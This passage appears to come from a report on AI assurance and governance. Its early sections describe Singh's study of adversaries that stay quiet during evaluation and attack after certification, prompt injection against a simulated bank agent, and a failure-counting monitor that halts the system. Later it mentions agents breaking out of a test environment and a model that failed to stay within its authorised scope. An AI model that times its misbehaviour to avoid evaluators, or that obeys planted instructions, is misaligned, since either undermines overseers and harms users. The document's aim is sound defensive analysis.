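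All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way after the decision as before it. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) worked out what happens when that assumption fails. In Singh's scenario, an evaluator watches a series of trials, issues a certificate once the results are good enough, and then stops monitoring. An adversary does nothing during the trials and attacks afterwards. The adversary could be an outsider who can alter what an AI system reads, so the model itself need not be deceptive.

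The argument is simple. While the adversary does nothing, the evaluator sees exactly what an untampered system would have shown, and therefore certifies the compromised system just as often as a sound one. Making the test longer or stricter doesn't help, because there is nothing yet to detect. Let H be the number of tasks that nobody inspects after certification, v the failure rate under attack, p the failure rate of a sound system, and c the chance that the evaluator certifies a sound system. The expected number of extra failures is then:

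H × (v − p) × c

With 1,000 later tasks, a 50% failure rate under attack, a 1% rate otherwise and a 95% chance of certification, the attack causes about 466 extra failures. The length of the test appears nowhere in the formula. The result does depend on several assumptions:

- The adversary can leave everything the evaluator observes unchanged, not only the failure rate.
- The adversary learns that the evaluator has issued the certificate, and can still interfere afterwards.
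- Nobody inspects later operation or can revoke the certificate.
- The evaluator certifies sound systems at least some of the time. An evaluator who approves nothing escapes the result, but is no use to anyone.

The theorem shows what a finite test cannot rule out if such an adversary exists, but it does not show that any particular system has one.

Singh also tried the strategy in simulations, including one in which language models planned the movements of several robots. After certification, the attacked system ordered the robots too close together in 34 of 36 trials. The test was lenient, since it was designed to rule out only failure rates of 88% or more and issued the certificate after three clean trials. The experiment shows that waiting until after certification can work, but the claim that stricter tests would also fail rests on the theorem.

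A second experiment, in a simulated bank, used a better comparison. Singh took 48 assessments that had ended in certification and continued each one twice, for four tasks each time. One continuation had malicious instructions planted in the text the AI agent read, and the other did not. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of the 192 tasks with the planted instructions and in none of the 191 completed tasks without them.

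It may seem demanding to assume that the adversary learns about the certificate, so Singh gave another language model the attacker's role and only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was still running. On average, the model put the chance that it was past certification at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. It committed 2.07 violations per eight uninspected tasks, compared with 1.41 for a version whose hints were coin flips. But when Singh counted unclear outcomes in the way least favourable to the finding, the difference shrank and was compatible with zero.

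Continued observation changes the result because the adversary can no longer attack without leaving evidence. Singh's monitor keeps a running count of failures, compares it with a reference rate fixed in advance, and permanently stops the system if the count becomes implausibly high for that rate. The number of failures beyond those expected at the reference rate can then grow only roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, even if the adversary can see the monitor's calculations. A hundred times as many tasks would allow a little more than ten times as many excess failures, compared with a hundred times as many from an unmonitored attack.

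In live tests, this monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run of 24 tasks. It stopped 45 of 48 attacked runs and none of the 48 clean ones. Part of the reduction came from runs ending early, after about 12 tasks on average. Violations per task performed fell from 0.50 to about 0.31.

The guarantee holds only if reports of what happened are trustworthy and nobody can override a stop. The monitor also cannot undo harm that occurs before the alarm. If an adversary could recognise the hospital's 200 weekly test orders, those tests would not be enough. The hospital would also have to watch the outcomes of real orders, and its chief pharmacist would have to be able to halt the drafting at any time.

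### The Challenger O-rings

The best-known case of an organisation misreading its own record is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which involved no adversary. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. A primary and a secondary rubber O-ring were supposed to seal each joint, and the design did not allow for hot gas damaging them.

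In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept such damage. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded a primary ring. Engineers blamed the protective putty in the joint and found in tests that a ring with deeper erosion could still seal. They judged the risk acceptable. In late 1982, NASA stopped classifying the secondary ring as a dependable backup, but the flights continued. When more rings came back eroded in 1984, the engineers had a limit to compare the damage against, and they had come to expect erosion within it.

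The damage then got worse. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, engineers found soot where gas had blown past a primary ring. That spring, a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal, and gas eroded the secondary ring behind it. NASA managers placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for one flight after another.

On the evening before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather because the forecast was far below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier launch. After NASA managers challenged their evidence, Thiokol's managers conferred in private and withdrew the recommendation. The engineers had been unable to prove that the launch was unsafe, although contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe.

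Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept departures from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. Her account is unsettling because engineers analysed each problem and followed the procedures, and she did not find managers knowingly breaking the rules. Each acceptance became the starting point for the next, so the standard moved from no damage to limited damage, and then to damage that the second ring had so far contained.

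The space shuttle's successful flights before the Challenger accident justified much less confidence than NASA managers had. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which by the rule of three still allowed a chance of disaster of about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a disaster to establish the managers' figure.

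The record also contained a warning that the participants missed. When they discussed temperature that evening, they focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. A link between cold and damage appeared when the commission later included the undamaged flights. All four launches with joints at 63°F or colder had shown damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

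### Why near misses reassure people

After a disaster, investigators often find warnings in the records of the organisation that failed, but they seldom check whether similar organisations that did not fail had such warnings too. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which outcome each participant sees.

In the first study in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only chance prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. The near miss therefore did little to make participants question the manager's decisions.

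In their second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested what people would do next by having students operate a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. They gave two groups the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than feared, so a careful person might lower their estimate of the risk. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this reasoning did not fully explain their results. People who had read about near misses felt safer, but did not necessarily think that failure had become less likely. An organisation can therefore keep the same failure rate on its risk form while its staff act as though the rate had fallen. The hospital guards against this by recording in advance what action it will take at each threshold.

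How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took greater risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. If a pharmacist stops a tenfold overdose, the hospital can record that its check worked, or that only one tired pharmacist prevented a fatal dose. Both descriptions are accurate, but the hospital is more likely to keep the check if it records the second.

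A near miss can mislead even someone who had no part in the original decision. This effect is different from escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course because they chose it.

### The same mistake with AI agents

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He was mainly concerned with agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or running code. A language model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email, a technique called prompt injection. Rehberger argued that companies nevertheless increasingly let agents act on untrusted text, and skip human oversight because "it worked last time". He wrote that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".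 The programmer Simon Willison shared this worry in a post about the essay, also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious and widely reported economic harm.

Singh's bank experiment shows how large an error that confusion can cause. Someone who saw only the 191 tasks without an attack would calculate an upper bound of about 1.6% on the rate of security violations. Under attack, the same agent failed half the time. The bound was correct only for tasks without an attack, so it was almost worthless for judging the agent's security under attack. The experiment used a simulated bank and an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, so its figures do not show how often current agents would fail in a real bank.

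Events since the essay support part of Rehberger's warning. The quiet period ended in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as the evaluation organisation METR reported that August. However, Rehberger had mainly described a different attack, in which an outsider hijacks an agent through planted text. The incident also does not show that a run of successes had made anyone less careful, which is the central claim of normalization of deviance. Testing that claim would require records of how companies changed their checks over time and the reasons they gave.

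The comparison with Challenger is also limited, because O-rings came back from flights with damage that engineers could measure, whereas an agent that has never encountered a hidden instruction shows no sign of how it would respond to one. Its clean record may therefore give even less warning than the shuttle's did. But a company can attack its own agent thousands of times in a copy of the real system, at little cost and without endangering anyone, and count the failures. If the agent withstands those attacks, the company has evidence that another month without accidents could not provide.

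## Widening use without making withdrawal unaffordable

A company can end an attack on a copy of its system at any time because nobody relies on the copy. But the longer people use the real system, the more they usually lose if it stops. This can make an approval permanent in practice, even while every clause that allows withdrawal remains in force.

### How dependence builds

Suppose the invented hospital group renews its approval twice. Over those years, the pharmacy buys stock-control software that reads the AI's drafts. Two pharmacists leave, and the group does not replace them because drafts take less time to check than handwritten orders. New doctors learn to correct drafts but seldom write an order from scratch. The group signs a contract for its ordering software at a price based on the drafting system staying in use. Many doctors also grow fond of the system and would resent losing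 it.

Each decision is reasonable, and none changes the wards, tasks or model version in the approval record, so a committee that read only the record would not notice the decisions. Together, they could raise the cost of returning to the old procedure from €50,000 to €200,000, the two figures in the group's earlier calculation.

### The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to remove Anthropic's AI from all its systems, and journalists recorded many of the obstacles. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its model Claude was the first that the military allowed on its classified networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The two sides then disagreed because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance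 of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, traced the designation to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model", although an internal memo also warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. The order did not rest on a finding that Claude had made dangerous errors. The courts split over whether the government had acted lawfully. A judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The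 appeals court relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates, and on tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In November the government was still opposing Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

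The memo, dated 6 March, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology. It allowed exemptions only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The main difficulty was the software around the model. A source close to the defence contractor Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Military Times reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system. The head of another contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, at least twice as long as the phase-out.

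Staff also resisted, and some delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Some people who stopped using Claude went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

The department missed its deadline. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, an official told the BBC on 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the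 matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They also described Claude as part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. When asked in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*), so the department may still have been using it for other purposes.

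The 220 days are a poor estimate of how fast the Pentagon could drop a model that had proved dangerous. Some staff had reason to delay because they thought the order was pointless or expected a settlement. They would not have had those reasons if the model had made a fatal error. But Palantir would have had to rebuild the same software whatever the reason for the order, and an immediate stop would have left more analysts working in spreadsheets during a war.

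The weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the same order because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The company made this forecast in the first week. Michael later told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

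### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users can make a withdrawal difficult even when there is no software to rebuild. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for paying subscribers, and the company did so within days.

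OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some users protested again, but this time they had two weeks' notice and OpenAI did not reverse the decision. The 0.1% figure understates the remaining attachment, because most ChatGPT users did not pay and could no longer select the model. Even so, restricting GPT-4o to subscribers for six months had kept new free users from becoming attached to it, so its retirement disappointed fewer people.

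OpenAI did not present the August removal as a response to a safety problem. If it had been one, users' attachment would have complicated the decision, because people who talk to a chatbot every day suffer most from losing it and are also the most exposed if it gives harmful advice.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the price of acting on a suspicion

David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

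A simple model shows what the dilemma means for an approval. Let p be the probability that a suspected flaw is real, L the loss that withdrawal would avoid if it is, and C the switching cost, which the hospital's calculation called W. Assume that the replacement does the job equally well. If it does the job worse, the lost value belongs in C too. The organisation should withdraw the system when:

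p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

Suppose L is $50 million. When C is $0.5 million, the organisation should withdraw the system once the probability of a flaw exceeds 1%. When C has grown to $10 million, the organisation should wait until the probability exceeds 20%. To move from 1% to 20%, it would need evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the flaw is real as if it is not. The system stays in use while the organisation gathers that evidence.

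This version exaggerates the effect because it holds L fixed. A flaw usually does more damage when more people use the system. If a company extends a system from one department to 20 similar ones, C may rise from $0.5 million to $10 million, but L may rise from $50 million to $1 billion, leaving the threshold at 1%. The threshold rises only if C grows faster than L. Suppose the company instead extends the system to four departments, so that L is $200 million, but lets its old procedure lapse and connects other software to the AI, so that C is again $10 million. The threshold is now 5%.

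The approver therefore has to watch how deeply each department depends on the system as well as how many departments use it. Withdrawal can suddenly become harder, for example when the last employee who remembers the old procedure leaves. L, the harm that withdrawal would avoid, can grow more slowly than use, because withdrawal cannot avoid harm that has already happened, such as faulty code in products that customers own. L can grow faster than use if one flaw could affect every department on the same day and overwhelm the people who would have to respond. In that case, the threshold for withdrawal falls as the system spreads, and the company should withdraw it on a weaker suspicion.

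Even if the threshold stays at 1%, the absolute cost matters to the person who has to act. The hospital's chief pharmacist may be willing to stop a system on a 1% suspicion when stopping costs $0.5 million. At $10 million, he would probably ask for permission first, whatever is written in the record, and the hospital may not have the money.

OpenAI caused much less disruption when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Reuters reported that month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up income and perhaps some ground to competitors, but no customer had rebuilt software around the model, cut staff because of it or grown attached to it. The three cases cannot isolate the effect of dependence,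 because the developer was acting on a safety finding only in Astra's case. They do show the disruption a developer avoids by acting before release.

### Whether to wait or learn by using

Acting is easier before an AI system is released, but some harms appear only in use. Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt such a technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argued for slow adoption when use is hard to reverse. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may contain a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster reveals the danger at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. The disaster's timing does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident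 that the technology is safe.

A planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses should let a sector switch once its immediate gain exceeds:

μ × λ × η × S

Here μ is the current probability that the danger exists, λ the rate at which an existing danger is discovered, η the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and S the loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. In this model, the only reason to delay is that a sector may be unable to switch back. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it outperforms the old one.

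In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the danger exists, and it would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. By then, the probability that the danger exists would have fallen to about 3%. If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower for the better technology because the model assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage. The journal version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), specifies that this result holds only if the damage is large. In the original paper, Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the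 real values, so the 40 years is not a forecast.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the harm. They may even adopt in the wrong order, because the most dangerous uses can be the most profitable.

Gans (2024) replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questioning Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about the danger whether or not anyone uses the technology. He called this "lab learning". In his two-period model, people learn only through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

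Let b be the benefit of full use in one period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight that society gives to the second period. If society can reverse its decision, full adoption in the first period is worth:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third is the benefit in the second period, which society gets only if no harm has appeared, because it stops if harm appears. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). Gans's manuscript has d − δb in the denominator, but that does not follow from the payoff he starts with.

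Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. If society could not learn whether the technology is harmful, it should adopt it only when the probability of harm is below 25%. If society learns through use and can withdraw the technology, it should adopt it at any probability below about 39%, because harm in the first period would lead it to withdraw the technology before the second. The following table applies Gans's equations to the same figures. For lab learning, it assumes that tests have a 50% chance of discovering a real harm during the first period.

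| How society learns | Can it go back? | First-period use if harm is 20% likely | First-period use if harm is 27% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not learn | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 69% | 45% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

In the model, partial adoption is the best policy when society cannot reverse adoption and learns only through use. An optimist who would otherwise have adopted everywhere holds back, while a pessimist who would have adopted nowhere accepts some use in order to learn.

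The two sides are therefore closer than their main conclusions suggest. Gans accepts a precautionary motive when adoption is irreversible, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn. They disagree about how much anyone can discover without real use, which depends on the harm. Gans expects lab learning to work when a product behaves in the field as it did in the test, and to work less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. The hospital could find out in a test that the model gives wrong doses for patients with kidney failure, but could hardly find out that pharmacists will stop reading the drafts carefully after a year.

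Gans's case for speed also depends on someone noticing the harm. In his model, if a technology is harmful, full use is certain to reveal it. Where staff report few of the injuries that occur, wider use brings the same exposure to harm but much less information about it.

Neither model lets the planner pay to make adoption easier to reverse. Gans treats adoption as either reversible or not, and Acemoglu and Lensman fix the probability of getting stuck. An organisation, however, can spend money to keep C low while it learns from use.

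Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combined both kinds of learning in one model. In the model, a firm expands a technology that it cannot scale back, and it may know more than the regulator and care less about harm. They proved that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may expand in each period based on the evidence so far. Among the policies with this guarantee, it is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proof assumes that nobody exceeds the cap, and it does not determine how high a real cap should be.

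### Keeping withdrawal affordable, and what that costs

The hospital's record already limits how fast use can spread, because no ward may join unless the month-nine study supports the claim. In the earlier calculation, a year's use on three wards saved €300,000 in staff time, so keeping six similar wards waiting for a year would cost about €600,000. The cap also slows learning, because three wards produce a third as many orders as nine, and rare harms take longer to appear. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, nevertheless recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. A cap on wards alone would not address most of the hospital's dependence on the system, so the group should also limit how many other programs may read the drafts, and require the committee's consent before anyone cuts a post because of the system.

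An organisation can also widen the system's permissions in steps. The hospital might allow the AI to draft orders first, then to send repeat prescriptions for a few low-risk drugs, and later to send others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a related policy in which regulators first decide whether an algorithm needs a restricted trial, then use the results to release or withdraw it. In the early stages, hospital staff would have to do work that the AI might do safely, and each step would need its own study. People may also come to expect each stage to lead to the next, so the record should state which result would send the system back a stage.

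A fallback keeps C, the cost of going back, low only if people maintain it. The hospital could have doctors write one order in ten themselves, which would give up about a tenth of the time saved, worth €30,000 a year. If this practice keeps C at €50,000 instead of €200,000, it saves €150,000 in a year when the group has to withdraw the system. On money alone, it pays for itself only if the chance of such a withdrawal is above one in five each year. A hospital that expects fewer withdrawals could have doctors write one order in 50, or accept the extra cost to protect patients during a sudden changeover.

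The fallback could instead be a second AI model from another company. That would have helped the Pentagon, and it protects customers if a supplier suddenly suspends a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. But the organisation has to test, certify and update both models, and its software has to work with either. A second model also gives less protection against flaws that both share, such as vulnerability to prompt injection, so the hospital still needs doctors who can write orders.

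The hospital won't know whether the fallback works until staff use it. It could switch the drafting system off for one day every three months and record how long the wards take to adjust, which other programs fail and how many errors the pharmacists catch. Four days a year on three wards would cost about €3,300 in lost time savings, plus the wages of any extra staff. Patients might face more risk on those days, so the group should begin with one ward on a quiet day and have an extra pharmacist present.

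A rehearsal on a planned day with extra staff will make withdrawal look easier than it would be in an emergency, but it replaces a guess about C with a measurement, which the group can enter in its approval record beside the error rate. If the wards take longer to adjust with each rehearsal, or if managers keep postponing it because the wards cannot spare the system for a day, C is rising even though the scope has not changed.

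## Enforcing conditions that fall due after release

A hospital that keeps postponing its rehearsals is failing to meet a duty it accepted in return for permission to use the system. The month-nine study could also be postponed. Nobody has a long record of how often organisations meet such duties for AI, but researchers have counted how often they are met for medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved on early evidence.

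### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS crisis, for drugs against serious diseases with few treatments. To get regular approval, a company normally has to show that its drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. For accelerated approval, it can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage or the amount of virus in the blood, if the FDA considers the surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.

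The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit exists. It agrees a timetable with the FDA, which publishes the trial's status. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out, the FDA can ask the company to withdraw the drug, and can begin formal proceedings if the company refuses.

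The arrangement has a claim, evidence, a scope, a condition and a withdrawal rule, but no expiry date, so the company can keep selling the drug until somebody acts. European regulators, by contrast, have to renew conditional authorisations every year.

### Most companies finish the trial, but many finish late

In *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, Omae, Onishi and colleagues (2022) traced 48 drugs that received accelerated approval for diseases other than cancer between June 1992 and May 2018. The FDA had approved them for 57 indications (specific medical uses). By January 2022, companies had fulfilled 69 of the 86 trial requirements (80%), and the FDA had converted 43 of the 57 indications to regular approval. The median time from approval to the end of the trial was 39.4 months.

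A company can fulfil the requirement with a trial that fails. Nine trials, covering eight indications, did not verify that the drug worked, yet the FDA's records list five of the nine as fulfilled. For three of the eight indications, other trials showed a benefit and the FDA converted the approval. It also converted the approval of a tuberculosis drug that had performed as well as its comparison drug but no better. Three other indications still had accelerated approval in January 2022. The FDA withdrew only one approval because of the failed trial. That approval, for an antibiotic combination to treat a resistant infection, had been in place for 136 months.

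The hospital should therefore record separately whether the month-nine study took place and whether it supported the claim. A manager who saw only that the study was completed could assume it had supported the claim when it hadn't.

These figures do not show how many trials were on time, because some companies had almost 30 years to finish. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) compared trials with their deadlines in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*. They found 177 trial requirements for drugs approved between January 2012 and July 2021, and the median time allowed was 3.5 years. By September 2021, 100 of the requirements had been met or were due, and 54 of those were late. Companies had met 27 of the late requirements, a median of one year after the deadline, and had withdrawn the drug's indication in three other cases. The remaining 24 trials were still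 incomplete, half by at least 1.8 years past the deadline.

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 cancer drug indications approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still pending. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.83 years. It was 3.81 years where the confirmatory trial had already begun at approval and 7.31 years where it had not. The comparison rests on only 31 withdrawals and the two ranges overlap widely, so an early start may not account for the whole difference. But a trial that begins later will usually report later, and patients keep taking the drug in the meantime.

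### What the public paid for, and why companies had little reason to hurry

*Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (Skydel, Egilman and colleagues, 2022) measures how much public insurers spent on drugs while their approval was still conditional. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes for older people and people with low incomes, spent $67.9 billion through 2020 on 37 drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. They spent $11.1 billion of this before the FDA converted the drugs to full approval, and another $5.8 billion on drugs that it had not converted by the end of 2020, together a quarter of the total. Much of this money may still have helped patients, since many of the drugs later passed their trials, but when the insurers paid, they did not know which drugs would pass.

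Conversion to regular approval did not always mean that anyone had shown patients lived longer, because for 23 of the 38 drugs in the full sample, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate endpoint as its main measure. A drug could receive accelerated approval for shrinking tumours, then regular approval for delaying their growth. The hospital would make the same mistake if it confirmed the supplier's test scores with more test scores and never counted the errors that reached patients.

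The inspector general of the US health department, whose office audits the FDA, gave two reasons why trials ran late. Once a company can sell a drug, it may have little incentive to finish the trial promptly, and patients may have little incentive to join a trial of a drug they can already get, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021, according to MedCity News.

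A company that expects its drug to succeed has more reason to hurry. Skydel and colleagues found that median annual spending on a converted drug rose from $35 million before conversion to $199 million after it. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, as doctors got used to the drugs and the FDA approved them for other diseases. The incentive to delay is strongest for a company that has begun to doubt its drug, which is when patients most need the result.

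### Makena, from approval to withdrawal

The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection for preventing premature birth, in February 2011. The supporting trial enrolled 463 women who had already had a premature baby. Of those given the hormone, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The FDA required a larger trial to establish whether the babies were also healthier.

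American doctors were already prescribing the hormone, so researchers had difficulty finding American women willing to risk receiving a placebo. About three-quarters of the participants came from other countries, many of them from Russia and Ukraine. The trial enrolled 1,740 women and reported its results in 2019. About 11% of the women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and babies in the hormone group were no healthier.

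The manufacturer argued that the participants had faced a lower risk than the American women who were taking Makena. This argument had some merit, because only about 22% of the women on placebo had given birth before 37 weeks, far fewer than in the first trial. However, the trial included so few American women partly because the drug was already in use in the United States. Early use had weakened the study meant to test the drug, and the manufacturer could then cite that weakness as a reason to keep selling it.

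In October 2019, the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawing Makena's approval. The agency's drug centre formally proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. At that hearing, in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, 30 months after its proposal, about four years after the trial results and 12 years after the original approval.

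Companies have formally contested only two other proposed withdrawals, according to Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a white paper from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review. The withdrawal of Avastin for breast cancer took 11 months under the old procedure, so Makena was an extreme case. But the FDA typically worked privately to persuade companies to withdraw, according to AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*. A company that expected a long hearing had a strong position in those negotiations.

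### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress strengthened the FDA's authority in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Previously, the agency could tell companies that a trial should be under way, but "we couldn't say it must," senior FDA official Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay said, according to RAPS. Companies now have to report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approvals.

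The first power matters most because the FDA can use it before anyone depends on the drug. A company has more reason to begin its trial before it can sell the drug than after. According to Clinical Leader (2026), the FDA wrote in 2025 guidance that if it decides a trial must be under way, it does not intend to approve the drug until the company has begun one. The agency judges whether a trial is under way by its target completion date, its progress and whether the company has started enrolling patients.

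The early data are encouraging but limited. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* (2024) reported that of 11 new products that received accelerated approval in 2023, only one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had no confirmatory study under way or completed. But many companies had started these studies early even before the reform. Among the cancer indications with a final outcome in Tibau and colleagues' study, 75% had a trial under way at approval. If the underlying rate had also been 75% in 2023, there would have been about a one in five chance that at least ten of the 11 products met the standard.

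The FDA still makes exceptions. In September 2025 it gave accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company did not have to begin enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial until early 2026. The company had planned to pay for that trial by selling a voucher that it would receive only if the drug was approved. A rule without exceptions could have kept the drug from these patients.

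Withdrawals have become more common: Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer indications between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. The reform does not explain all of this increase, which began earlier. The inspector general's report, published before the reform, found that half of all withdrawals took place after January 2021. In April 2021 the FDA asked its advisers to discuss in public six cancer indications that remained approved despite failed trials. After that meeting, companies voluntarily withdrew four such approvals before the end of the year. Public attention may have helped bring about these withdrawals, even without new legal powers.

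The only contested withdrawal under the new procedure so far concerned Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It took seven months, compared with Makena's 30. But the manufacturer had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so the case shows little about how the procedure would work for a drug that many patients were taking.

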